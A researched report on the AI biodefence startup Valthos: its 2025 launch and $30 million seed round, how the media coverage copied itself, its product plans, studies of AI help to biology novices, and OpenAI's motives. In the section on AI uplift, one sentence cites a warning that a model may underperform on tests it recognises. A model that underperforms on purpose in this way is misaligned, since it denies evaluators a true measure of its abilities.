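# Valthos: its October 2025 launch and $30 million funding round

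## The launch on 24 October 2025 and how it was reported

Valthos is a New York company that builds AI software to identify biological threats and update the medicines that work against them. It launched publicly on Friday 24 October 2025 and announced that it had raised $30 million from the OpenAI Startup Fund, which OpenAI manages, and two venture capital firms, Lux Capital and Founders Fund.

Valthos works in biodefence, which means detecting, preventing and responding to harmful biological agents, whether they are natural viruses, laboratory escapes or weapons. A medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug, antibody or diagnostic test for use against such an agent. Two startup terms also appear in the announcement, "stealth" and "seed round". A company in stealth is working but has not publicly announced itself, though it may be hiring and raising money. A seed round is a startup's first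 sizeable sale of shares to professional investors, and Valthos raised the $30 million in its seed round.

Valthos explained why it exists in a blog post that morning. AI has widened access to dual-use biotechnologies, which can eliminate diseases or create them. "Today, it's faster to weaponize biology than to advance new cures," the company wrote, in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats*.

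### About a year in stealth

Valthos was founded in November 2024. Company databases don't all give the right year. Built In's *Valthos*, a profile on a recruitment site, gives 2024, but Startups.fm's *Valthos* gives 2020.

The secrecy that followed was fairly loose. On 4 June 2025 Kathleen McMahon, the chief executive, appeared on TBPN, a live online talk show about technology and business. According to a written digest of the interview, TBPN's *Ex-Palantir life sciences lead Kathleen McMahon on the rising bioterrorism threat* (2025), she had left the software company Palantir "a few months ago", was building something in biosecurity, and declined to go into specifics. The interview came seven months after the founding, so either "a few months" is loose or the company was founded before she left Palantir.

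Four days later, on 8 June, a job advertisement, Valthos' *Founding Engineer* (2025), went up on the public jobs board that Lux Capital keeps for the companies it backs. Valthos called itself "an applied biological intelligence company" and described a team of software engineers from Palantir and machine-learning engineers from DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and the Broad Institute (a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts). It said the work was for "federal and commercial use", and asked applicants to email a project they were proud of. Anyone who read the advertisement could learn the company's name, its field, one of its backers and roughly whom it hoped to sell to more than four months before it "emerged", but not the founders' names or the size of the round.

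Valthos's blog post, X posts by McMahon and Grace Isford, a Bloomberg article and a TBPN appearance by McMahon all came out within hours of each other on 24 October. McMahon wrote on X that "we're running out of time" to put better biodefence systems in place. Isford, a partner at Lux Capital, called Valthos a Lux "incubation", which means that the firm helped to create the company as well as investing in it. McMahon had been on TBPN before, but this time could name a company. A second digest, TBPN's *Valthos raises $30M from Founders Fund, Lux Capital, and OpenAI* (2025), covers that conversation.

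Deal databases date a later press release to 29 October, so a reader who relies on them will place the announcement five days late. One database entry, MergerLinks' *OpenAI Startup Fund led a $30m Seed round in Valthos*, includes McMahon's statement that the central problem in biodefence is asymmetry: "It's easier to make a pathogen than a cure." The blog post made a slightly different claim, about speed, and McMahon had added cost on TBPN. In one sense attackers had the faster job long before language models, because a new drug has to pass through years of trials and a weapon does not. The newer part of the argument, clearest in TBPN's digest, is that AI is widening the gap by bringing work that once needed a state programme within reach of a small group of graduate students. None of these short statements includes a figure.

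### The two founders

McMahon ran the life sciences business at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and large companies. In a launch-day post, Isford credited McMahon with building that business as well as leading it. According to TBPN's account of the June interview, some of the work there was logistics, such as getting patients, medicines and staff to the right place at the right time in a clinical trial. The rest was joining up individual patients' medical records, laboratory samples and genetic sequencing results in a secure and auditable way. The data work is closer to what Valthos set out to do, since biodefence also depends on making sense of sensitive biological data from many places.

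The June interview is also the best evidence of how McMahon thought about the problem before there was a product to promote by name. The arrest of two Chinese nationals accused of trying to smuggle a crop-killing fungus into the United States prompted the interview. McMahon considered the case predictable and thought planners worry a great deal about anthrax and smallpox but too little about diseases of wheat or rice.

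McMahon then said that a good defence needs three things. Someone has to detect a new pathogen before it causes an outbreak. Scientists have to design or update an antibody or similar medicine quickly once they know what the pathogen is. Investigators have to establish whether the outbreak is natural, engineered or the work of a state, because the answer determines whether the Defense Department, the State Department and allied governments contribute their own resources. On detection, McMahon argued that the United States already gathers a good deal of genetic sequence data, from wastewater among other sources, but lacks the software to interpret it. That may well be right, though one would expect this view from someone who was building such software at the time.

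Tess van Stekelenburg, the other founder, came to Valthos from investing. *Tess van Stekelenburg*, a biography on Lux Capital's website, describes master's study in computational neuroscience and biological sciences at Oxford and University College London, then leading research at Oxford on AI methods in computational neuroscience. (Computational neuroscience uses mathematical models to study how brains work.) Van Stekelenburg also co-founded a software startup before joining Lux, where the investments span AI, biotechnology and aerospace.

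Van Stekelenburg had looked for years for a biodefence company to back, then helped to start one without leaving Lux. In November 2026 Lux still listed van Stekelenburg as a partner, and the biography mentions Valthos only in a list of Lux's early investments, next to much larger companies such as Anduril and Databricks. One of Valthos's two founders was therefore a partner at one of the three funds named in the announcement, both at the launch and a year later. Readers of the launch coverage needed to know this, but some reports left it out.

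### Interviews, posts and copies

A search for news of the launch turns up a dozen or more articles, but very little of the coverage is independent. Bloomberg did its own interviews, and much of what other outlets printed came from its article. TBPN interviewed McMahon live, which makes it a first-hand source for what the company wanted to say, though this was a friendly launch-day talk show appearance rather than an investigation. PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments and commerce, had no interview and worked from the blog post, the company's website and the posts on X. Because it quoted and attributed them, its article remains one of the more useful records of the day. Decrypt, a news site best known for covering cryptocurrency, also worked from the posts and the website. It sent questions to Valthos and got no reply.

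A quotation from McMahon shows how the copying worked. McMahon said that "the only way to deter an attack is to know when it's happening", and went on to talk about updating countermeasures. GMX's *OpenAI invests in new AI startup to prevent terrorist bio-attacks* (2025), on the news pages of an email provider, credits the statement to Bloomberg. Investing.com's *OpenAI backs biosecurity startup Valthos with $30 million funding* (2025), online by 12:26 on launch day, introduces the same sentence only as McMahon's explanation of the company's mission. A reader who saw both could easily think they came from two separate conversations, but there was only one.

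Headlines made larger claims as the story spread. Valthos had written about characterising biological sequences and updating medicines. GMX described this as preventing terrorist attacks, and *OpenAI funds biosecurity startup 'Valthos' to stop AI-engineered pandemics* (2025), from the Pakistani broadcaster Geo News, went further. Elsewhere, reporters adopted the company's own promotional language. *Valthos*, on the startup funding site Pulse 2.0, opens by saying that the company is emerging "to safeguard humanity from the accelerating threat of programmable biology". The newsletter item *Valthos aces A.I. Bio*, from This Week in Startups, was slightly more detached, noting that the company also planned to move into precision medicine, "once it sorts biodefense, of course."

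Some later pieces were even further removed from anyone who knew the company. On 3 November, Built In NYC, a site for New York technology workers, published *Valthos Secures $30M Seed Funding for AI Biodefense Systems* (2025) under the byline "Built In Staff, With AI". Software drafted it from press releases and company blogs, and an editor reviewed it. A cryptocurrency site ran *AI Biodefense Startup Valthos Secures $30M Funding*, by Solomon M., which lists IndexBox, Medial and DeepMind as external sources, but not Valthos or Bloomberg. DeepMind's only known connection with the story is that some of the Valthos team used to work there.

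Reuters is the main exception among the later reports. Its mid-November story on OpenAI's investment in another biosecurity startup, Red Queen Bio, mentioned that OpenAI had backed Valthos the month before. The Malaysian newspaper The Star ran the story as *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025). The mention is only one sentence, but Reuters has its own reporters, and their report puts OpenAI's backing beyond reasonable doubt.

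### Wrong city, wrong people

Some basic facts became distorted as the story was repeated. Several accounts of the launch put Valthos in San Francisco, but it is in New York, according to Reuters, Investing.com and the company's page on Lux Capital's jobs board. The mistake may come from the June job advertisement, which listed both cities as locations for the post. However, the advertisement also told candidates that the last step was a visit to "our office", in the singular, so it was weak evidence for a San Francisco headquarters. Some writers may also have assumed that Valthos was in San Francisco because OpenAI, one of its investors, is based there.

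The errors about people are more serious. Copies of Decrypt's story on other sites disagree about who leads the company. McMahon is the chief executive. PYMNTS, TBPN and Investing.com all use that title for McMahon, and PYMNTS does so when quoting McMahon's own posts.

Catenaa's *Valthos AI Biodefense Startup Launches with $30M Funding* (2025), which came out on 29 October and looks like a rewrite of Decrypt, was less accurate about van Stekelenburg. It calls the co-founder "a computational neuroscience researcher at Oxford" in the present tense, but van Stekelenburg had done that research before becoming an investor. The error obscures the link between the company and one of its funders, Lux Capital, where van Stekelenburg was a partner. GMX, which was copying Bloomberg, correctly introduced van Stekelenburg as "of Lux Capital".

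### Why an incident monitor listed the launch

The launch of Valthos is listed, oddly, as a "hazard" in an online monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor gathers news reports about AI and sorts them by the harm involved. A "hazard" means that the development or use of AI could plausibly lead to significant harm, while an "incident" means that harm has occurred. The entry, titled *OpenAI Invests in Valthos to Counter AI-Driven Biosecurity Threats* (2025), includes the statement that "no actual incident has occurred yet."

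The stated reasoning is that the news report discussed how people might misuse AI to make bioweapons, that this is a plausible future harm, and that a startup's efforts to counter the danger do not remove it. Each step fits the monitor's definition, but the hazard label ends up on the company when it should apply to the bioweapons. The same thing happened in November, when OpenAI invested in Red Queen Bio. OECD's *OpenAI Invests in Red Queen Bio to Counter AI-Enabled Bioweapon Threats* (2025) is also a hazard entry about a company that wants to reduce the risk.

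The monitor marks the summary and reasoning in both cases as AI-generated. The Valthos entry also carries a notice that its contents should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its member countries. Software filed a news story about bioweapons under the threat the story described, so the entry does not show that the OECD considers Valthos dangerous.

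## What Valthos says its software will do

Valthos argues that because a pathogen is cheaper, faster and easier to make than a cure, defenders have to recognise a new threat sooner and adapt a medicine to it before it spreads too far. In its launch post, which PYMNTS quoted, the company described AI systems that "rapidly characterize biological sequences and update medicines in real time". The software is meant for government and life sciences experts.

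Besides responding to attacks faster, governments can make them harder to carry out, for instance by having suppliers check orders for synthetic DNA. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026), an overview for people who want to work in the field, sorts defences into four layers: delay, detect, withstand and combat. Valthos's plans seem to fit under detect and combat. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), has a chapter on attribution, meaning working out who was responsible for an attack. McMahon had stressed attribution in the June 2025 interview, but it is missing from the main accounts of the product at launch.

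### From a wastewater sample to a medicine

Valthos has given only short public descriptions of its product. The outline below comes from Bloomberg's launch article, which Infinity Compliance reposted in full as *OpenAI backs a new venture trying to thwart AI bio attacks*, and from TBPN's digest of McMahon's launch-day interview.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Stage at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
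| Gather data | Air and wastewater monitoring and other biological data, from government and commercial sources | One combined body of data | Described as existing |
| Characterise | Genetic sequences and other signals in that data | A possible threat and an account of its risks | Described as existing |
| Forecast | Data on a pathogen in circulation | Its likely form in about two weeks | Unclear |
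| Update | The pathogen's details and an existing countermeasure | A revised design | In development |
| Make and distribute | The revised design | Doses for patients | Planned, through partners such as drug companies |

The last column depends heavily on Bloomberg's choice of tenses. Its reporter wrote that the software "pulls together" data and identifies threats, that the company was "developing" the systems for updating countermeasures, and that it "plans" to bring in manufacturing partners. Even the present tense may overstate what the software could do. Valthos' *Member of Technical Staff*, a job advertisement that was online in April 2026, was for a product engineer to lead the design of "a new platform for biodefense", including the screens on which users would see anomalies. Perhaps Valthos had working analysis tools by then but no finished product. By June it was telling applicants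 for another job, in Valthos' *Growth Operations*, that its customers included federal agencies, national laboratories and pharmaceutical companies, but it did not name any or explain what they used.

The first step can fail because nobody has taken a sample for the software to analyse. According to the Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, one variant of H5N1 bird flu circulated in North American wild birds for about three months before anyone identified it in September 2024. Faster analysis shortens a delay like that only if somebody has already collected and sequenced the right samples. The think tank IFP also complains of months-long delays in monitoring new pathogens. Wastewater covers a whole city at once, but it contains very little of any one virus, so laboratories have to sequence a great deal of it to find something rare. The data also sits in many different systems, and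 Valthos has advertised for engineers to work inside customers' organisations and connect it.

Characterising a sequence means working out what organism it came from, how it differs from known relatives and whether the differences matter. Some of this is routine, but it is harder to notice something dangerous without knowing in advance what to look for. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, has tested AI agents on such work with Aclid, a company that screens DNA orders. The manuscript *biosecbench-surveillance* describes the test tasks, which include classifying variants, finding markers of toxins or drug resistance, and tracing a sample to its likely source. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Pathogen Genomic Surveillance* reports that the agents had most trouble deciding whether a weak signal was real and whether someone had engineered a sequence, both of which matter for biodefence.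 LatchBio concluded that current agents might not be reliable enough to analyse surveillance data as it arrives. Valthos may do better with specialised models, but it has published no results to compare.

False alarms are a problem even for a very accurate system, because attacks are so rare. Suppose the software checks 10,000 samples a week and wrongly flags one harmless sample in every thousand. Analysts would investigate ten false alarms each week, possibly for years, before they saw a real attack. If they started to ignore the alerts, the system would be of little use when it did detect an attack.

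The two-week forecast is the most distinctive part of the plan. McMahon told TBPN that analysts need to know what a threat will look like in two weeks, as well as what is circulating today, so that they can prepare countermeasures. With a natural virus that laboratories have followed for years, a model can learn from thousands of past sequences which mutations tend to spread. The forecast is likely to be weakest for engineered pathogens, Valthos's main concern, because they would have no such history and the first few samples from an outbreak would provide little data.

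The technology is also dual-use, because a model that can predict which changes would help a virus spread could also help someone who wanted it to spread. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who told the Financial Times that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". OpenAI limits access to its own biology model, GPT-Rosalind, partly for similar reasons. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a programme in May 2026 that lets vetted developers and US government partners use the model for defensive work.

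Updating an existing medicine makes more sense than starting again each time. JPEO-CBRND, the Pentagon office that develops defences against chemical and biological weapons, says that with "platform" technologies, developers use a first medicine to set up standard procedures and tests, and a second to confirm that they work. Later candidates then move through development much faster, partly because the regulator already knows the process. The office is trying this with antibodies against botulinum toxin.

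An antibody designed on a computer may still bind its target poorly, fall apart in storage or cause harm in the body. McMahon told TBPN that Valthos also wants to increase confidence that a computer-designed countermeasure will work before anyone pays for expensive validation. That would save money and time on bad candidates, but the good ones would still need testing. Valthos evidently agrees, since the job in its advertisement for a computational biologist, *Member of Technical Staff*, includes designing "wet-lab experiments" (experiments on real biological material) to evaluate its biologics. Biologics are medicines, such as antibodies, made with living cells.

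Valthos' job posting *Member of Technical Staff* lists adapting and further training existing "biological frontier models" as part of an applied AI role. Other companies can do the same, including Red Queen Bio, which also has funding from OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* that the company uses AI to design antibodies against bird flu and future viruses.

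Valthos has said least about the last step. McMahon acknowledged on TBPN that manufacturing and supply chains are major problems, but said they were not the company's initial focus. Drug companies usually need a government contract to justify making a medicine for an outbreak that might never happen. The essay *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* points out that the US budget proposal for 2026 would have cut $361 million from BARDA, the federal agency that pays for much of this work.

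### From months to hours

Decrypt's launch story included the claim that Valthos's technology could cut the response to a biological threat from months to hours. That is plausible if "response" means using software to get from a genetic sequence to a list of candidate designs, but not if it includes testing a medicine and giving it to a patient.

The Covid-19 vaccines are a good check on the claim. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's sequence in January 2020. US regulators authorised the vaccine in December, about eleven months later. An instant design would have saved only a few days. Laboratory work, clinical trials and building up production took most of the time, even in an emergency effort with enormous public funding.

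Antibodies and other drugs can take longer to design than that vaccine did, so Valthos might save more time on those. Better predictions could also reduce the number of failed candidates, and a proven platform could shorten testing and review. The biggest saving might well come from noticing outbreaks earlier. If the software helped someone notice one a month earlier, every later step would start a month sooner. Even together, these savings would not reduce the whole response to hours.

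A similar phrase appears above *Member of Technical Staff*, a reposted Valthos job advertisement for a forward deployed engineer. According to this text, which looks like the job site's own wording, the company's algorithms predict how pathogens evolve and suggest treatments "in hours, rather than weeks". This claim is narrower than Decrypt's and easier to believe, but neither includes a measurement.

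As of early December 2026, Valthos does not appear to have published a paper, a benchmark result or a demonstration. Machine-written notes on the job site Simplify mention a Valthos "technical brief" of 16 September 2026, but searches do not turn up the brief. Some of the company's claims would be fairly easy to test in public. Valthos could give its software only the virus sequences available on some past date, have it forecast the next two weeks, and compare the forecast with what happened.

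### Medicines for cancer and the immune system

Valthos sees biodefence as only the first use of its software. In the launch post it wrote that its work "lays the groundwork for the adaptive, precision therapeutics of tomorrow". Pulse 2.0, paraphrasing the same post, describes a future in which medicine can deal immediately with any threat to health, including one that arises inside the body. MTEC's *Project Biosecurity, Inc*, a company description in a consortium directory, gives cancers, viruses and the immune system as examples of "highly adaptive systems" that Valthos wants to read and shape.

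These have evolution in common. A tumour's cells mutate, and those that survive a drug multiply, much as a virus can change until an antibody no longer recognises it. Software that predicts the next change in a virus might therefore also help cancer doctors. Cancer poses quite different practical problems, though. It evolves separately in each patient, so the data would come from biopsies and blood tests instead of a city's sewage, and regulators would have to decide how to approve a medicine whose design keeps changing. Valthos has not publicly named a disease it will start with, a drug candidate or a date.

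### How much AI helps an attacker

The plan's urgency depends on the idea that AI is making biological attacks easier. Bloomberg's article opened with a scenario in which a terrorist "without much training" uses AI to engineer a virus. Researchers have tested something close to the first part of that scenario by measuring whether AI helps untrained people with laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest such experiment, run by the research organisation Active Site. Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together modelled a standard virology workflow. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous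 requests. All participants had four hours of training in using such models before the researchers randomly assigned them to groups.

About four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the workflow, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group. The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four. The result is evidence against a dramatic benefit to novices from those models, but it can't rule out a moderate one. So few people finished that even a doubling of the completion rate would probably not have been statistically significant. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also notes that the AI group made modest gains in intermediate progress.

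AI has helped novices much more with work done entirely on a computer. The same review describes a 2026 study of eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Models also do well on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions written by 57 expert virologists. The best models score about 52% on one version, compared with about 22% for experts, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). But the paper calls the evidence on biological risk "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific", and warns that a model may underperform on a test it recognises.

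Training also seems to matter. People with some university biology can ask more precise questions and spot wrong answers more easily. In January 2026 the podcast host Robert Wiblin discussed Anthropic research in which biologists with doctorates got more help on weapons-relevant tasks from each new generation of models. This fits McMahon's warning about small teams of graduate students better than Bloomberg's scenario of an untrained terrorist.

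The newest evidence doesn't settle how much current models would help in a laboratory. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection reported a small trial comparing its new model, Beam, with the Chinese model Kimi K3 as an aid to novices (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Participants only wrote plans, which nobody tested in a laboratory, and the results were not statistically significant. Reflection's own laboratory trials were still at an early stage. Anthropic has disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins, as Kaelber (2026) notes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. Those cases show interest in misuse but don't show that the users could carry out an attack.

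So far, AI has clearly helped people with analysis and planning, but the evidence that it helps with hands-on work is much weaker. Valthos's software would likewise speed up analysis and design for defenders, but the slow work of testing and manufacturing would remain. Scharfman and Strahle argue that AI therefore favours attackers, since the physical infrastructure of defence does not grow as fast as computing. If they are right, faster software would help defenders, but factories and trial capacity would matter at least as much.

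## The $30 million: who invested, how much and why

The announcement gave the $30 million total and named three investors: the OpenAI Startup Fund, Lux Capital and Founders Fund. It left out how much each invested and what the company was worth after the deal.

Without a valuation, nobody outside the deal can work out how much of Valthos the investors bought. Their $30 million would have bought 30% of the company if it was worth $100 million after the investment, but only 10% if it was worth $300 million. The figures may exist in paid databases. Nasdaq Private Market's *Valthos Stock*, a page on a marketplace for shares in private companies, has columns for price and valuation but hides the numbers from casual visitors.

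### Seed or Series A, and who led

Most sources, including a TBPN digest that covers an interview with the chief executive, call the deal a seed round. A few writers call it a Series A, the round that usually follows, once a company has a product and some early customers and wants to grow. The mistake is understandable, because seed rounds usually raise a few million dollars and this one was several times larger. US securities law doesn't define either term, so companies largely choose their own label. "Seed" is much better supported here and suits a company that was still building its main product.

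Sources disagree about who led the round. A lead investor negotiates the price and terms, and usually invests the most. MergerLinks names only the OpenAI Startup Fund as lead, while the funding tracker Raising.fi names both the OpenAI fund and Founders Fund. Built In NYC and Preqin's *Valthos, Inc*, a profile in a database of private investments, list all three as leads. According to PYMNTS, the company's own post said only that its investors "include" the three.

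The best-supported account is that the round had joint leads, though neither Built In NYC nor Preqin gives its source. Some sites named OpenAI as the sole lead, perhaps because it came first in the company's list and is by far the best known of the three. It's safer to say that OpenAI's fund backed the round than to say it led.

### A filing from April 2026

A US company that sells shares privately normally has to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, by filing a Form D. Valthos filed one on 1 April 2026, according to *Valthos Inc* on Innolope, a site that summarises these filings. In it, the company reported raising $27,299,986 of a planned $27,499,963.

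That differs slightly from the announced figure, and the date is more than five months after the launch. The databases list two more versions.

| Source | Amount | Date | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company announcement, via PYMNTS | $30 million | 24 October 2025 | OpenAI Startup Fund, Lux Capital, Founders Fund |
| Preqin | $27.29 million | August 2025 | The same three, plus Definition Capital |
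| Nasdaq Private Market | $500,000, $4 million and $23 million | 24 October 2025 | The same three |
| Form D, via Innolope | $27,299,986 | Filed 1 April 2026 | None named |

The Form D could be a late notice of the announced round or an on-time notice of a new one. Companies have 15 days from the first sale to file. If Valthos met that deadline, it made the first sale no earlier than 17 March 2026 and has raised more than $57 million in total. If the notice covers the announced round, Valthos filed it months late. Startups often file late, sometimes to keep a round private. Under the exemption that most of them use, a missing notice doesn't by itself make the sale unlawful.

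The late notice seems more likely. Preqin lists only one deal, for $27.29 million, which is $27,299,986 truncated to two decimal places. It probably took the amount from the Form D, and may have taken the August date from there too, because the form has a box for the date of the first sale. An August closing would also make sense because Valthos was already advertising for engineers in June, and startups often wait a couple of months between closing a round and announcing it.

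But Preqin might have found the amount in one place and the date in another. Nasdaq Private Market is no more reliable. Its three lines add up to $27.5 million, almost exactly the size of the offering in the Form D, but the same page describes Valthos as a maker of software for lawyers and puts it in San Francisco. Both databases could have copied the amount from the notice and attached it to the only round they had on record. The date of first sale would settle the question, but Innolope leaves it out. Until that date is public, a second round remains possible, although nobody had announced one by early December 2026.

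If the filing does cover the announced round, it leaves out about $2.7 million. Rounding probably doesn't explain the gap, since most companies with $27.3 million would say "$27 million" or "more than $27 million". The announced total may have included money Valthos received earlier, since it had existed since November 2024 and must have had some funding. Or Valthos may have sold securities to investors outside the United States, which a company can do under different rules and leave out of a Form D.

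If Nasdaq Private Market's three lines are right, they may show how Valthos put the round together. Startups often take their first money under agreements that turn into shares at the next proper round, usually at a discount, and those shares then appear as separate classes with their own prices. The $500,000 and the $4 million could be early money of this kind, in which case the new investment in 2025 was closer to $23 million. This is a guess based on the figures, and nothing from Valthos or its investors confirms it.

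Only Preqin mentions Definition Capital, which it lists as a current investor. This doesn't contradict the company, whose word "include" means it may have left some investors unnamed. Definition Capital's involvement is plausible, but Preqin's profile is rather careless. It leaves OpenAI's fund off the list of current investors, even though the same page describes the fund as a co-lead.

### Lux Capital and Founders Fund

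Lux had the closest ties to Valthos. It helped create the company, and *OpenAI backs biosecurity startup Valthos with $30 million funding*, Investing.com's launch report, describes co-founder Tess van Stekelenburg as a Lux "venture partner". The title's meaning varies between firms, but it often refers to someone who finds and supports investments without a full partner's authority. Innolope's summary of the Form D lists only the two founders, van Stekelenburg and McMahon, as directors. A Form D must name every director, so Founders Fund and OpenAI apparently had nobody on the board when Valthos filed it.

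Investment firms that incubate a company often receive shares before outsiders have set a price. Lux's stake in Valthos could therefore be much larger than its part of the $30 million alone would have bought, though the terms are private. An incubating firm that also invests has conflicting interests in the price, since it wants its existing shares to look valuable and its new ones to be cheap. Bringing in other large investors helps manage this conflict, because they have a strong incentive to resist a price that is too high.

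Founders Fund is connected to Valthos through Peter Thiel, who co-founded both the fund and Palantir, McMahon's former employer. Palantir spent years sending engineers to work inside government agencies before that work brought in much revenue, and Valthos has recruited for the same kind of role. Founders Fund was also an early investor in SpaceX and the weapons company Anduril, which both depend heavily on government contracts. That history makes it less likely than most investors to be put off by slow public-sector sales.

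Valthos raised the money when biotech funding had fallen to its lowest level in over a decade, according to PitchBook, which tracks private investment. It was better placed than a typical biotech startup because investors could just as easily count it as an AI or defence company, and both sectors were attracting plenty of money in 2025. None of its three named backers is a specialist biotech fund.

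Software is also cheaper to develop than drugs, which can each cost hundreds of millions of dollars to take through clinical trials. Built In NYC reported that Valthos would spend its money on software infrastructure and more engineers. The company had nine employees at launch, and $30 million would have covered their salaries for several years, even in New York. The weak market could still hurt Valthos indirectly if the drug companies it needs as manufacturing partners have less money to spare.

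### Whose money OpenAI's fund invests

The OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in Valthos, got its money from Microsoft and other outside partners, so it is a little misleading to say that OpenAI itself invested. OpenAI set up the fund in 2021 to back young companies that use AI, and it manages the fund. Until 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also legally controlled the fund, an odd arrangement that OpenAI described as temporary and then ended.

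OpenAI therefore chose to invest in Valthos but may have used little of its own money. The fund's outside investors would expect most of any profit. OpenAI would get a relationship with the company and some credit for choosing it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, presented the investment as support for "countervailing technologies", according to GMX, repeating Bloomberg. The idea is that if AI makes some attacks easier, someone should build tools that make them less likely to succeed. GMX also reported that Valthos was OpenAI's first investment in biosecurity.

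### Red Queen Bio, three weeks later

The second came on 13 November 2025, when OpenAI said it would lead a $15 million seed round in Red Queen Bio and Kwon said the company would consider backing other startups working on similar problems, according to a Reuters story carried by the Sunday Guardian, an Indian newspaper. This time the investor was OpenAI itself. TechInformed's *OpenAI leads $15 million seed in Red Queen Bio for AI biosecurity* names OpenAI as the lead investor in Red Queen Bio and the Startup Fund as an investor in Valthos. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised Red Queen Bio, also names OpenAI as the lead.

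The companies' work overlaps, but Red Queen Bio is closer to a drug developer. It plans to use leading AI models and automated laboratories to map the biological threats that AI could enable and prepare countermeasures in advance. According to TechInformed, its other investors are Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures. According to The Star, co-founder Hannu Rajaniemi told Reuters that defences should grow at least as fast as the efforts of people trying to misuse AI models.

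The Red Queen Bio deal also involved a conflict of interest, according to a Reuters story reposted by LexisNexis. Red Queen Bio was a spin-out from Helix Nano, a company developing mRNA medicines that had helped OpenAI write tests for biological risk. Altman and Nicole Seligman, a member of OpenAI's board, had both invested in Helix Nano and were due to receive shares in the new company. Kwon also had an indirect stake, which OpenAI valued at less than $2,500, through the startup incubator Y Combinator. OpenAI said that none of the three took part in approving the deal, and that its chief compliance officer and board members without a conflict reviewed it instead.

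OpenAI and its fund supplied only part of the $45 million raised in the two biosecurity rounds. OpenAI shared the $15 million round with at least three other investors, and its fund shared the $30 million round with at least two others.

### Free access to a biology model

In 2026 OpenAI began to support biodefence in other ways. It introduced GPT-Rosalind in April and opened the model to vetted developers in May through the Rosalind Biodefense programme. It promised to "sponsor access" for them and help them launch their products. The intended uses included epidemiological modelling, or predicting how a disease will spread. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* also lists early-warning systems, diagnostics and vaccine development.

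This programme is separate from the Valthos round, though some websites conflate the two. It began seven months after Valthos announced its funding, and it offers access to a model and technical help but does not involve buying shares.

OpenAI's later action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, describes a future in which societies "can detect threats sooner". Earlier detection is also the first half of Valthos's pitch. OpenAI has also committed $1 million to biosecurity research grants, including some for NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Scientific American could not establish how much NTI received.

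### Paying for defences or profiting from the risk

OpenAI makes models that may help people build biological weapons, and it also funds defences against those weapons. This can be read generously, as taking some responsibility for a danger it helps to create, or more suspiciously, as finding a way to benefit from that danger.

On a generous reading, OpenAI was funding defences against a risk it could not remove by stopping work. Other companies also make capable models, and some publish them for anyone to download and modify. Better detection and faster development of medicines would help against misuse of any of these models, and against natural outbreaks. OpenAI also has unusually good information about what its own models can do. In July 2025, three months before the Valthos launch, it began treating its product ChatGPT agent as "high capability" in biology under its own safety rules,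 as a precaution, though it had no proof that the product crossed that line. If OpenAI believed its own warning, it ought to have been spending money on defences, and governments were slow to do so. In its action plan, OpenAI argues that new capabilities should strengthen society's resilience "faster than they increase risk".

On a suspicious reading, OpenAI benefits from fear of AI-designed pathogens, even if nobody there wants an attack. If that fear grows, so does demand for biodefence software, and shares in the companies that sell it become more valuable. Many of those companies will need powerful AI models, which OpenAI sells. Free access to GPT-Rosalind could turn government laboratories and their suppliers into paying customers later. When critics ask why OpenAI releases models that could be dangerous, it can also point to Valthos and Red Queen Bio, which might persuade a politician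 that strict rules are less urgent.

Direct profit is an unlikely motive for OpenAI because the sums are so small. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time of the Valthos round, and the whole $30 million is 0.006% of that. Even if Valthos became a hundred times more valuable, the gain would be small relative to OpenAI's value, and most of it would go to the Startup Fund's outside investors. Selling models to biodefence companies and governments might eventually bring in more, but the sponsored programme costs OpenAI money for now.

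The small sum also weakens the generous reading. If OpenAI really thinks that its products could contribute to a pandemic, a share of a $30 million round is very little to spend on preventing one. But the investment brought OpenAI a good deal of favourable attention, including headlines about it fighting bioterrorism, most of which named OpenAI before Valthos. Reputation is therefore a more convincing selfish motive than money, and OpenAI could easily have had a sincere motive as well.

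How OpenAI treats its own models matters more than why it invested. If Valthos's software works, it will be just as useful whatever OpenAI's reasons were. The investment would do harm if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards because it thought somebody else was building the defences. OpenAI vets the developers who use GPT-Rosalind, which suggests it isn't doing this. A clear warning sign would be OpenAI citing its biodefence investments as a reason to release a model it had found to be dangerous in its own tests.

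## Staff, customers and ties to the US government

Valthos had nine people at launch, according to a Bloomberg article reposted by Infinity Compliance, and no dependable count has come out since. Startups.gallery, a directory of young companies, lists Valthos as having 11 to 50 employees, on a page that includes a job posted in April 2026. The company has probably grown, but the range is wide and directories often estimate headcounts.

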